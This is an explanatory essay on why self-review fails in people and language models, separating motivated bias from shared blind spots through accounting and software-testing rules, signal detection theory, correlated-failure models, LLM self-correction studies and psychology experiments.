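# Motivated bias and shared blind spots: two reasons self-review fails, in people and in language models

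## What are the two reasons for not letting people check their own work?

In self-review, the person or language model that produced a piece of work also checks it. Many institutions forbid or restrict this. The US securities regulator bars auditors from auditing books they kept themselves, and software engineering textbooks advise programmers to have someone else test their programs. The common justification, that nobody judges their own work well, combines two claims, one about what the reviewer wants and one about what the reviewer knows. A rule that deals with the reviewer's motives may do nothing about gaps in their knowledge.

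Suppose a shop's specification for its website says that delivery is free on orders of £50 or more, and a programmer misreads this as *more than* £50. She writes the program to charge for delivery on an order of exactly £50, then writes a test that expects that charge. The test passes, but both the program and the test are wrong. She would miss this bug even if she were strongly motivated to find it, for example by a large reward for every bug she found, because she based the test on the same misreading as the program.

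A second programmer reads the specification correctly but types the wrong comparison sign, so his program has the same fault. His employer pays a bonus for finishing by Friday. He tries orders of £20 and £80, sees the right result both times, and declares the work done, although he knows that £50 is the case worth trying. Without the bonus he would probably have tried it, and he would have recognised the wrong result at once.

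The producer is whoever makes the work, and the reviewer is whoever judges whether it is right. In self-review they are the same. The second programmer shows motivated bias, which is a distortion of the reviewer's judgment by an interest in the verdict. That interest can be money or just a wish not to look foolish, and the reviewer may not be conscious of it. The first programmer has a shared blind spot, which is an error the reviewer cannot see because the producer and reviewer have the same gap in knowledge or skill. Someone reviewing their own work necessarily has the same gaps as the producer, but two people can share a gap as well. A colleague without the Friday bonus would solve the second programmer's problem, but a colleague would solve the first programmer's problem only by reading the specification differently. Both cases result in a false acceptance, in which the reviewer passes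 work that is wrong, and nobody could tell from the two programs which reason was responsible.

### Both reasons in the written rules

Accountants have the most elaborate rules on the matter. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics for the profession worldwide. The code appears in the 2025 edition of IESBA's handbook, which IESBA's *Now Available* (2025) announced, and in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of ACCA, a large professional body that has adopted the code. The code lists five "threats" to an accountant's conduct, two of which matter here. The self-interest threat is that "a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence a professional accountant's judgment or behavior". The self-review threat is that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous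 judgment made", or of an earlier activity, when relying on those results for a current task. The earlier work may be the accountant's own or that of someone else in the same firm or employing organisation.

The first definition clearly describes motivated bias. The second could describe either motivated bias or a shared blind spot, because it gives a situation and a bad outcome but not the cause. An auditor may evaluate last year's valuation badly because overturning it would be embarrassing, or because she still believes the mistaken assumption on which she built it. Extending the definition to colleagues does not show which cause is meant, since people in one firm share its reputation as well as its training and methods.

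IESBA's self-review and self-interest categories do not separate ignorance from motive, though some of its examples might suggest that they do. Under self-interest it lists an accountant who discovers a significant error in earlier work by the same firm. That makes sense, because once the accountant has found the error, the remaining problem is the temptation to keep quiet. Under self-review it lists an accountant who reports on how well a client's financial systems work after having installed them, and one who prepared the original data behind the records under examination. Another self-review example concerns technology whose design drew on the knowledge, expertise or judgment of the accountant or the firm, which sounds very like a shared blind spot. These examples might suggest that self-review is reserved for errors nobody has found yet. But in the same list IESBA puts an accountant who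 lacks the expertise to use and explain a piece of technology under *self-interest*, although the problem there is ignorance.

American regulators came closer to naming a cause. In the release explaining its auditor-independence rule, in effect since February 2001, the SEC (the US Securities and Exchange Commission) described two concerns about auditors who sell other services to their clients. The first was the money, which it addressed mostly through disclosure of the fees. The second was that some services, including bookkeeping and certain valuations, were ones it considered incompatible with objectivity whatever the fee. In the SEC's example, an auditor who has appraised an important asset at mid-year "is less likely to question his or her own work at ...".

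This treats authorship as a problem in addition to payment, but the argument is still mostly about willingness. The SEC described objectivity as "a willingness to go without reluctance wherever the data lead", and reluctance to reopen one's own appraisal can easily be understood as not wanting to have been wrong. In the proceedings, the appeals to knowledge came from the other side. Some commenters argued that an auditor who does more work for a client understands its business better and therefore audits it better. The SEC replied, in the words of its former chief accountant, that this argument taken to the extreme would have the auditor keeping the books. It did not mention that an auditor who keeps the books might carry a misunderstanding from them into the audit.

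A reviewer's interests can also favour accuracy. Academics at the SEC's hearings pointed out that auditors have reputations to protect and lawsuits to fear. The SEC accepted this but doubted that it was enough, because damage to reputation spreads over the whole firm while the income from a client goes largely to one partner and one office. Motivated bias therefore depends on who gains and who loses from the particular verdict, and its direction can't be predicted just from knowing that a reviewer has a stake.

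Part of the case for the accountants' rule rests on public confidence, not on either of these two reasons. Public confidence is a good reason for a rule, but it isn't evidence about how people miss their own errors. IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021), written by the board's staff, explains a new and stricter prohibition. An audit firm may not provide a service to a listed company or other "public interest entity" that it audits if the service might create a self-review threat, even if the sums involved are immaterial. IESBA reasoned that the public has heightened expectations of independence in these audits and that no safeguard could reduce the threat to an acceptable level. For other clients, it allowed safeguards such as review by a suitable person from outside the team.

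Glenford Myers separated the two reasons more clearly. The second principle in his textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*, is that programmers should avoid attempting to test their own programs, and he gave two arguments for it. The first is psychological. Programmers "really don't want to find errors in their own work", find it hard to try to break a program they have spent weeks building, and may subconsciously avoid finding errors for fear of what peers, a supervisor or a client will do. Myers compared this to stripping wallpaper, which is tedious at any time and almost unbearable if you hung the paper yourself. The second argument is that the program may contain errors because the programmer misunderstood the specification, in which case the same misunderstanding will probably go into the tests, as in the delivery charge example. More thorough testing does not help much with such errors.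 Myers gave the example of a programmer who should have written a routine that sorts in ascending order but wrote one that sorts in descending order. Testing every possible path through that code would be of little value, because it is the wrong program.

Writing down the expected output of each test in advance guards against motivated bias, but not against blind spots. Myers makes this his first principle because otherwise a "subconscious desire to see the correct result" will lead the tester to accept a plausible wrong one. The first programmer followed this principle but wrote down the wrong expected output.

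The two reasons may not be the only ones. In his psychological argument, Myers observed that writers know what a piece is supposed to say and so may not notice when it says something else. This fits neither reason well, since a writer who misses her own typing error has no interest in leaving it there and knows how to spell the word.

Myers extended his principle to whole organisations, where the problem is almost entirely one of motive. Managers can easily measure a project's date and cost but can hardly measure its reliability, so they judge the programming organisation by date and cost, and thorough testing looks like a threat to both. Myers accepted that programmers can find some of their own errors, but held that testing is more effective when someone else does it. Others have made a stronger claim and met resistance. Kaner (2004), in *Software Testing as a Social Science*, began his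 discussion by listing "Programmers Can't Find Their Own Bugs" as a myth, with a question mark after it.

Engineering standards turn the same concerns into requirements on the reviewer. IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a standard for verification and validation, which establish that a product meets its requirements and serves its intended use (current revision: IEEE, 2025). Where a project needs *independent* verification, the standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, from the Malaysian government's digital department, Jabatan Digital Negara, applies all three from the 2012 edition.

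Technical independence means that the reviewers did not build the system and form their own understanding of the problem it is meant to solve. This addresses the shared blind spot, because a reviewer who works through the problem afresh may read the specification correctly where the producer did not. Managerial independence means that the reviewers answer to a different organisation from the developers and decide for themselves what to examine. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget. Managerial and financial independence both address motivated bias, or the closely related problem of a reviewer who wants to look further but whose boss will not pay for it. In a chapter on independent verification, the US National Academies describe how tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut the checking just when large, hurried changes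 make it most necessary.

NASA, by contrast, defends independent verification mainly on the grounds that engineers can miss problems in their own work. According to its handbook, major projects such as the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found to have problems well into their operation, even though the agency's best systems engineers and software developers had worked on them. New methods, tools and perspectives then revealed more. Nobody in this account wanted to hide anything. The account draws on the experience of NASA's own verification programme, which has an interest in verification being valued, so it is better evidence of what the engineers believe than of how large the effect is.

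A project can easily have one sort of independence without the other. Consultants whom the project manager hires and can dismiss bring a fresh perspective, but they also have a reason to overlook problems. A separately funded inspectorate has no reason to be lenient, but if the developers trained all its staff, it may make the same mistakes they do.

### What "self" means for a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The developer sets the weights by running the model over large amounts of text and adjusting them to improve its predictions, then adjusting them further so that its answers satisfy human raters or pass automatic checks. This process is called training. The weights normally stay the same while people use the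 model. They contain whatever the model has learned about subjects such as arithmetic or tax law, including the gaps in that knowledge.

The other ingredient is the context, the text the model works from at a given moment, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A new session starts without the last one's contents unless the surrounding software copies them across. Chat software divides the context into messages and labels each with a role, mainly "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. When a model "looks back" at its earlier answer, it is processing text labeled "assistant". Developers can put any text under that label, including text the model never wrote.

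Developers also use models as judges, giving a model a question and one or more answers and asking for a grade or a preference. If the judge wrote one of the answers, this is self-review, even if the judge isn't told. Models also come in families, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models, whose members usually come from the same developer and share a good deal of training data and methods.

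"Self" can mean three things. In the narrowest sense, the reviewer is the same model in the same conversation, asked to check an answer it just wrote. The weights are the same, the earlier reasoning is still in the context, and the answer is marked as the assistant's. In a broader sense, the reviewer is the same model in a new session, where the user has pasted the answer as a document to inspect. It has the same weights, and so the same gaps in knowledge, but the earlier reasoning and the mark are gone. In the broadest sense, the reviewer is another model of the same family, with different weights but probably some of the same gaps. IESBA's self-review threat similarly covers both an accountant's own earlier judgment and that of a colleague in the same firm.

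No one can erase a programmer's memory of having written a program, leave the rest of her knowledge in place, and have her test it. With a language model, researchers can do this in a minute, because they can vary the knowledge, the conversation and the apparent authorship separately. Doing so has revealed a possible cause that the rules for human reviewers don't list. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studies this cause, the attribution effect, in which a reviewer's verdict on an identical text changes because the text appears as the reviewer's own.

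### The failure to be explained

Early hopes for self-review by language models were high, since it is so easy to ask a model to check its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its first answer without outside feedback, such as the result of running code or a hint that the answer was wrong. The models struggled to correct their answers to reasoning problems, and sometimes scored worse after the correction than before.

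A lower score means that the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This suggests that they weren't simply trying to approve their own work, since a reviewer doing that would leave the answers alone. The evidence isn't decisive, because a request to check an answer may itself suggest that something is wrong with it.

Tyen and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. The models did badly at finding the mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could often correct it when told where it was. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and reached a compatible conclusion. Correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, but there was little sound evidence that it worked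 when a model was merely prompted to produce its own feedback, except in tasks unusually well suited to checking. They too identified feedback, rather than revision, as the bottleneck. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), however, states the opposite view in its title.

All of this concerns the models of those years. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models go back over their own steps while solving the problem. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) discusses this behaviour.

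Myers had made the same distinction for programmers. He exempted debugging, which he defined as correcting errors already found, from his principle because the original programmer does it more efficiently than anyone else. For the producer, then, whether a person or one of these earlier models, the hard part is finding the error. Unfortunately, both reasons predict this, so it doesn't help us tell them apart. Either of the two programmers would quickly fix the program if shown the order for £50 and the line of the specification that governs it.

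## How does each reason lead to a missed error, and what would tell them apart?

Motivated bias and shared blind spots interfere with different steps of a review. A reviewer first forms an impression of whether the work is wrong, then decides whether that impression is strong enough to report. Motivated bias can distort the decision without changing the impression, while a shared blind spot prevents the impression from forming. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each step.

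### Evidence and the reporting threshold

A hypothetical reviewer checks 100 pieces of work that contain an error and 100 that are correct. Each piece gives her some amount of evidence of error, such as a total that looks too high or a step she can't follow. The wrong pieces give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so a few correct pieces look suspicious and a few wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version of the theory, the amounts for correct work and for wrong work form two bell curves of equal width. Each amount is measured by how many standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width) it is above or below the average for correct work.

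Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages. At d′ = 0, wrong work looks exactly like correct work to her, and as d′ grows, the curves overlap less. She flags a piece as wrong when the evidence exceeds her reporting threshold, c. Together, d′ and c determine her hit rate (the share of wrong pieces she flags) and her false-alarm rate (the share of correct pieces she flags).

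Suppose d′ is 2 and c is 1. The threshold is then one unit below the average for wrong work, and 84% of a bell curve lies above a threshold placed there, so she catches 84 of the 100 errors. The threshold is also one unit above the average for correct work, so she wrongly flags 16 of the 100 correct pieces. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, measure c from the midpoint between the two averages. On their scale her threshold is 0, so she favors neither flagging work nor passing it.

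If she has a reason to want the work to pass, then in the simplest model she sees the same evidence as before but demands more of it before flagging an error, so c rises to 2.5. She then catches only 31 of the errors and wrongly flags fewer than one correct piece in 100.

Now suppose she has no such interest, so c is 1 again, but she lacks some knowledge, and 78 of the 100 errors look exactly like correct work to her. She catches about 19 of the 22 errors she can see. She also flags about 12 of the other 78, because she flags 16% of everything that looks correct to her. The total is again 31, but she is right by accident in those 12 cases and probably couldn't say what was wrong.

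| Reviewer | d′ | c | Errors caught | Correct work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interest, no gap | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Interest raises the threshold | 2 | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Gap hides 78% of errors | 2 for visible errors, 0 for the rest | 1 | 31% | 16% |

If the reluctant reviewer lowers her threshold to 1, she catches 84 errors again. Lowering the threshold helps the reviewer with the gap much less, because her extra flags fall on correct work just as often as on the errors she can't see. To catch 84 errors, she would also have to flag about 80 of the 100 correct pieces.

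A researcher therefore can't tell from a count of missed errors which problem a reviewer has. The false-alarm rate helps, but measuring it requires including some correct work in the test. Sensitivity is then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the reluctant reviewer this gives −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2, so her sensitivity is intact. For the reviewer with the gap it gives −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, which is an average over errors she sees well and errors she doesn't see at all.

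Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory quality inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has changed. The distinction matters in practice because remedies for a changed threshold would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults.

A similar problem arose in research on inattentional blindness, in which people who are busy with one task fail to report something in plain view. Researchers had usually asked people whether they noticed anything unusual and taken "no" to mean that they saw nothing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, added two checks. They measured a false-alarm rate by asking the same question of people who had been shown nothing unusual. They also made people who had answered "no" guess a feature of the object, such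 as which side of the screen it had been on. In one experiment, 64% chose the correct side, against 50% expected by chance. The false-alarm rates showed that people were generally cautious about saying yes. Each person had only one critical trial, so the result describes the group, and some individuals may have seen nothing.

A researcher could test a reviewer with the same kind of forced choice, by showing her a correct and an incorrect version and asking which is wrong. Because she must choose, her reporting threshold no longer matters. In the worked example, the reluctant reviewer would choose correctly about 92% of the time and the reviewer with the gap about 59%. These figures probably overstate how well either would find errors when reviewing a single version, because comparing two versions shows where the error might be, and locating it is often the hard part.

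### What a high threshold shows about motive

The theory also shows how an interest affects the threshold. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard formula for the value of a threshold. The formula multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome (a caught error, a missed error, a false alarm or a correct pass) by its probability and adds up the results. The best threshold has the highest total.

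When d′ is 2, the reviewer's best threshold is c = 1 + ½ ln K. K is the harm a false alarm does to her divided by the harm a miss does to her, multiplied by the number of correct pieces for each wrong one. It leaves out harm to the people who will use the work. If the two mistakes harm her equally and half the work is wrong, K is 1 and the best threshold is 1. A threshold of 2.5 is best when K is about 20, for example when half the work is wrong and a false alarm harms her twenty times as much as a miss. If even a justified flag leaves her worse off than silence, perhaps because it loses her a bonus, it is in her interest never to flag anything.

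K is also about 20 when the two mistakes cost the same but only one piece in 21 is wrong. A reviewer with no stake in the result would then be right to set her threshold at 2.5. A high threshold is evidence of motivated bias only if it moves when the reviewer's stake changes, or if it is higher than a reviewer with no stake would set for the same work.

### When an interest reduces the search

In the model, an interest can reduce sensitivity as well as raise the threshold. The programmer with the Friday bonus, for example, had no evidence of an error to play down, because the bonus had led him to skip the one order that would have revealed it.

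Suppose an interest makes a reviewer search so carelessly that d′ falls from 2 to 0.5, while c stays at 1. He catches 31% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct work, the same rates as the reviewer with the gap. Many misses with very few false alarms suggest a raised threshold, but a reviewer with an ordinary false-alarm rate may still have motivated bias. Unlike the reviewer with the gap, the careless reviewer would do better if he wanted to.

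An interest might also change how the evidence looks to the reviewer. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* applies the theory to monkeys that earn more for one answer than for another. It treats the reward as moving the threshold, but points out that shifting the evidence in the opposite direction would produce the same choices. A reviewer who wants the work to pass may see a flaw clearly but demand more proof before reporting it, or the flaw may look trivial to her, and her verdicts would be the same in both cases. Both are motivated bias, so this distinction matters less here than the one between an interest and a gap.

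### Why a second review often finds little

Asking a second reviewer, or asking the same model again, helps less when both reviews miss the same errors. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1980s, while considering whether to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each answer. They hoped the versions would fail independently, as worn-out hardware parts often do. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions written by teams who never communicate still tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

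The same algebra applies to reviewers. Let t be the probability that a reviewer, picked at random from the available pool, misses a particular error. Two reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability t × t. The average over all the errors is

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

where E stands for the average over errors and Var(t), the variance, measures how much t differs from one error to another. The term (E[t])² is what you get by multiplying the two reviewers' overall miss rates, as if their misses were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard to find. In every other case, two reviews of the same kind leave more errors behind than the multiplication suggests. If one reviewer has missed an error, it is probably a hard one, so the next reviewer is more likely than usual to miss it too.

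Take 100 errors and reviewers who miss half of them on average. If all the errors are equally hard, 50 survive the first review and 25 survive the second. Now suppose that reviewers never see 40 of the errors and miss each of the other 60 one time in six. The average miss rate is still one half, since 40 + 10 = 50. But after two reviews all 40 of the invisible errors remain, along with one or two of the others, about 42 in all. A third review would reduce the total to about 12 if the errors were equally hard, but only to about 40 if they were not, and no number of further reviews of the same kind would get below 40. (An error counts as found here only if the reviewer can identify it, so accidental flags are excluded.)

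These two situations look the same after one review but differ after a second, which finds half of the remaining errors if they are equally hard to find and only one in six if they aren't.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Diversity still helped. Systems in which three versions voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some were worse than the best single versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Their programs had 429 coincident failures, where independence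 predicted about 115.

These studies make it plausible that some problems are hard for nearly everyone, though they concern the errors that programmers and agents make, not the errors that reviewers miss. Knight and Leveson's programmers had no apparent motive to fail on the same inputs. But a review can also stall without a gap in knowledge. If every reviewer answers to the same manager, they may all avoid the one error that would delay the project. That also makes t very uneven, and a third reviewer with the same manager won't help either.

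### Reviewers of different kinds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs written by different methods. For reviewers, let s be the probability that a reviewer of another kind misses a given error. The chance that both kinds miss it, averaged over the errors, is

E[s × t] = E[s] × E[t] + Cov(s, t)

The covariance, Cov(s, t), replaces the variance. It is positive if errors that are hard for one kind of reviewer tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different reviewers can both miss the same error less often than they would if their misses were independent.

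Suppose another reviewer checks the same 100 errors, and he also never sees 40 of them and misses each of the other 60 one time in six. If his invisible 40 are the same as hers, about 42 errors remain, as before. If they are a completely different 40, only about 14 remain, fewer than the 25 expected if their misses were independent. He is no better than she is on his own, so the whole improvement comes from his blind spots being different from hers.

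Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended both results from writing programs to finding faults in them, and illustrated them with data from an experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters trained students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it, and planted eight faults in each of two programs. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. Only 15% of the checkers missed one fault in the second program, compared with 94% of the testers, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

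From these figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of faults two reviews would leave in the second program. Two checks would leave 25.3% and two tests 32.9%, but one check and one test would leave only 17.9%. If the two methods missed faults independently, the mixed pair would leave 21.7%. In the first program, the covariance was very slightly positive, so the mixed pair would leave 19.9% instead of the 19.4% expected under independence, which is still less than two checks or two tests would leave.

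With only eight faults in each program, the exact percentages don't mean much. The students were also looking for other people's errors, so the data aren't direct evidence about self-review. But the students came from the same population and differed mainly in the method they had learned, so the data do show that two reviewers can have largely separate blind spots even when neither is more expert.

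### Four tests

To find out why a reviewer misses errors, a researcher can change one thing at a time and see whether the reviewer catches more. If the cause is motivated bias, changing what the reviewer stands to gain should make a difference. If it is a shared blind spot, only new knowledge should help. If it is the attribution effect, changing the apparent author should make a difference even when nobody has anything to gain. The attribution effect might raise the reviewer's threshold for reporting an error or weaken the evidence that there is one, so hit rates and false-alarm rates alone cannot identify it.

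The table gives the prediction for a reviewer affected by only one of the three. "Improves" means that the reviewer catches more real errors than flagging more of everything at random would catch. Testing in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the earlier conversation, is practical only for language models.

| Test | Motivated bias | Attribution effect | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
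| Change the payoff, for example by rewarding real errors found | Improves | No change | No change |
| Hide authorship | Improves if the interest is pride in one's own work; no change if it is a bonus for finishing | Improves | No change |
| Move the text to a fresh context | Improves only if the old conversation created the interest or revealed the author | Improves | No change |
| Use a reviewer with other knowledge, keeping the payoff and apparent author the same | No change | No change | Improves where the new reviewer's gaps differ |

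One of these tests alone seldom shows which reason caused a missed error. For example, a researcher may remove every label to hide who wrote a text, but a programmer may still recognise her own variable names, and a model may still recognise its own writing style. If the verdict stays the same, either authorship makes no difference or the researcher failed to hide it. The researcher can check by presenting a stranger's text as the reviewer's own. If the verdict changes, the cause may be pride or the attribution effect, and the researcher needs the payoff test to tell which.

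The payoff test has two weaknesses. People don't readily adjust their thresholds to the payoffs an experimenter sets, as Lynn and colleagues point out, so a reward that has no effect may have been too weak. A reward that does have an effect may have made the reviewer work harder, and most people probably find more errors when they work harder, whether or not they were biased. Offering the same reward for reviewing a stranger's work helps with the second weakness. If the reviewer improves just as much there, the problem was a general lack of effort and had little to do with having produced the work.

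Moving the text to a fresh context removes the assistant label, but it also removes the instructions and the earlier reasoning. Suppose a model misread a sentence early in a conversation and based everything afterwards on the misreading. In a new session, with the same knowledge, it may read the sentence correctly and do better, and a researcher might wrongly credit the missing label. To isolate the label's effect, the researcher has to keep the rest of the conversation and change only who appears to have written the text.

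Replacing the reviewer usually changes even more. A colleague who takes over the review knows different things, but she also didn't write the program and won't receive the Friday bonus. If she finds the error, we can't tell which of these differences mattered, and a miss is also hard to interpret because she may have the same gap in her knowledge. Language models from different developers may also share gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

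*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlapped more among the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So if a researcher has one strong model review the work of another from a rival developer, the two may differ less in knowledge than they seem to.

The causes can also occur together, and one can hide another. A programmer might have misread the delivery rule and also stand to earn a bonus for finishing on Friday. Without the bonus, she takes the time to try an order of £50, but the charge matches her misreading, so she still passes the program. The payoff test shows no change, although the bonus was affecting how she worked. Its effect on this bug would appear only after someone had explained the rule to her.

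## What do experiments on people show about each reason?

People who check their own work usually have a stake in it, know it well, and still lack whatever knowledge they lacked when they made it. A few experiments come close to separating these three conditions.

### An interest in someone else's work

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave people a stake in the verdict on work they hadn't produced. Within each experiment, everyone read the same facts, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from what they knew.

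Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the US, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. In one, a company buys a football team that loses money every year and records $212 million of the price as goodwill, an asset equal to the amount paid above the team's net worth. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The company's auditors also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

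The auditors were given their role in a few words on a page and had no real client. They also had reasons to be strict. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. The effect may therefore be larger with a real client. But auditors who approve bad accounts in practice risk a lawsuit, which could make the effect smaller than in a hypothetical case.

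The second experiment tested whether people could put an interest aside when paid to do so. The 112 participants, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, worked in groups of four: the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent advising each. The buyer and seller each stated what they thought the company was worth. Their agents endorsed or amended these figures in public reports, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. Each agent also gave a private valuation, which only the experimenter saw. Agents were asked to make this valuation as impartial as possible, and they earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

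In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. An agent who had knowingly exaggerated for a client would have had good reason to stop here, since the client would never know and exaggerating could cost the agent money. But the $7.8 million gap was no smaller than the gaps in the public reports, where the two groups differed by $7.4 million on the most a buyer should consider paying and by $6.8 million on the least a seller should consider accepting.

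The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but badly underestimated by how much. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private figure by about $0.9 million on average, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

This is good evidence that conscious cheating wasn't the main cause. It doesn't show that paying for accuracy has no effect, because every agent received the same offer, with no unpaid group for comparison. Three dollars may also have been too little. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have wanted their private figures to match their public ones.

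The experimenters did vary the rest of the agents' pay. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more as their client's deal improved, and some received whatever their client chose to give them afterwards. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even agents on the flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, favoured their own side. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee and the private gap was still $5.2 million. The gap didn't differ significantly between agents who had chatted with their clients, only sat beside them or never met them. But each combination of role and condition had about nine agents, so these comparisons could have detected only large differences.

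Being on someone's side was therefore enough to bias the agents, though wanting a particular answer may not explain all of the bias. Agents' private figures were correlated with their clients' public ones, so some agents may have started from the client's number and adjusted it too little. Still, the agents' role made a difference even after the analysis accounted for that number. Moore and colleagues suggest that agents had mostly thought of arguments for their own side, and that these arguments came to mind first when the agents tried to be impartial.

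If so, the payoff test can fail when the reward comes late. A reviewer who has spent a week thinking of reasons to pass the work may remember mainly those reasons, and a bonus for accuracy at the end won't supply the reasons to reject it that she never looked for. A researcher who saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had no motivated bias. Changing the payoff before the reviewer first reads the work would be safer.

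### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Moore's agents weren't reviewing their own work. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) studied authorship by having people judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs. In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online solved five short logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answers.

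On one of these problems, the experimenters showed each participant a false record of her earlier answer and presented her real answer and argument as the other person's. When the experimenters later explained the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected the argument they had written a few minutes before. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% for right ones. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the rejection rates were almost the same, at 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

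If the participants had only become harsher, they would have rejected more arguments of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. The second experiment shows how badly participants told the two kinds apart when they knew the answers were their own. They first gave quick, intuitive answers, then had to justify each one and could change it. On the problem that the experimenters later swapped, participants who didn't notice the swap had changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones, so a second look at the problem was not enough to help them.

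A shared blind spot can't explain most of these errors. The participants had learned nothing new about logic in those few minutes, yet most of those with a wrong answer rejected it when it was presented as a stranger's. Participants still accepted about a third of the wrong arguments, and some of those who did may have lacked the knowledge to see the flaw.

However, the swap both hid who wrote the argument and made it contradict what the participant believed she had said. If her real answer had been wrong, the false record credited her with the right one. She was then comparing a right answer with a wrong one, which is easier than finding a flaw in a single answer.

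The result looks more like a lack of scrutiny than a motive. Participants received a flat payment of about 70 cents, so they had no financial interest in any answer. Pride may have led them to defend the answer on record, but pride alone would have made them reject their right and wrong arguments equally often. Trouche and colleagues argue that people examine an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever made it, and people naturally agree with the conclusions of their own arguments. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a supporting test in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how they judged the arguments. Disagreement with the conclusion may therefore have mattered more than who participants thought had written the argument. The experiments didn't include a payoff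 test, which would have helped to settle the question.

The excluded participants are a more serious problem. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the experiments, points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to be those who had done well on the problems. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered the swapped problem correctly said they noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered it wrongly. The remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. Trouche and colleagues reply that some of the excluded people probably hadn't noticed either, since only 32% of those who said they had noticed could identify the swapped problem. Even so, the rejection rates are probably better evidence about careless reviewers than about careful ones.

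### Knowing a text too well

Myers had remarked that writers see what they meant to write. To test whether people find their own text harder to proofread, psychologists had participants spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, the participants proofread either their own essay or someone else's. The errors included correctly spelled words in the wrong place, such as "student like" for "student life", which anyone who could write the essay would recognise as a mistake.

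People found fewer errors in their own essays than in essays they had never seen. But participants who had first read an error-free version of another person's essay found more errors in it than people who were seeing the essay for the first time. After a second experiment, in which two weeks passed between writing and proofreading, the psychologists concluded that the writers' disadvantage probably came from extreme familiarity with the text and had little to do with having written it.

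In a later experiment, by contrast, familiarity with a text seemed to help people find errors in it, apparently because the errors stood out to a writer who knew the text well. A computer had changed small words such as "of" and "the" into other real words, both in passages the participants had written and in passages by other people.

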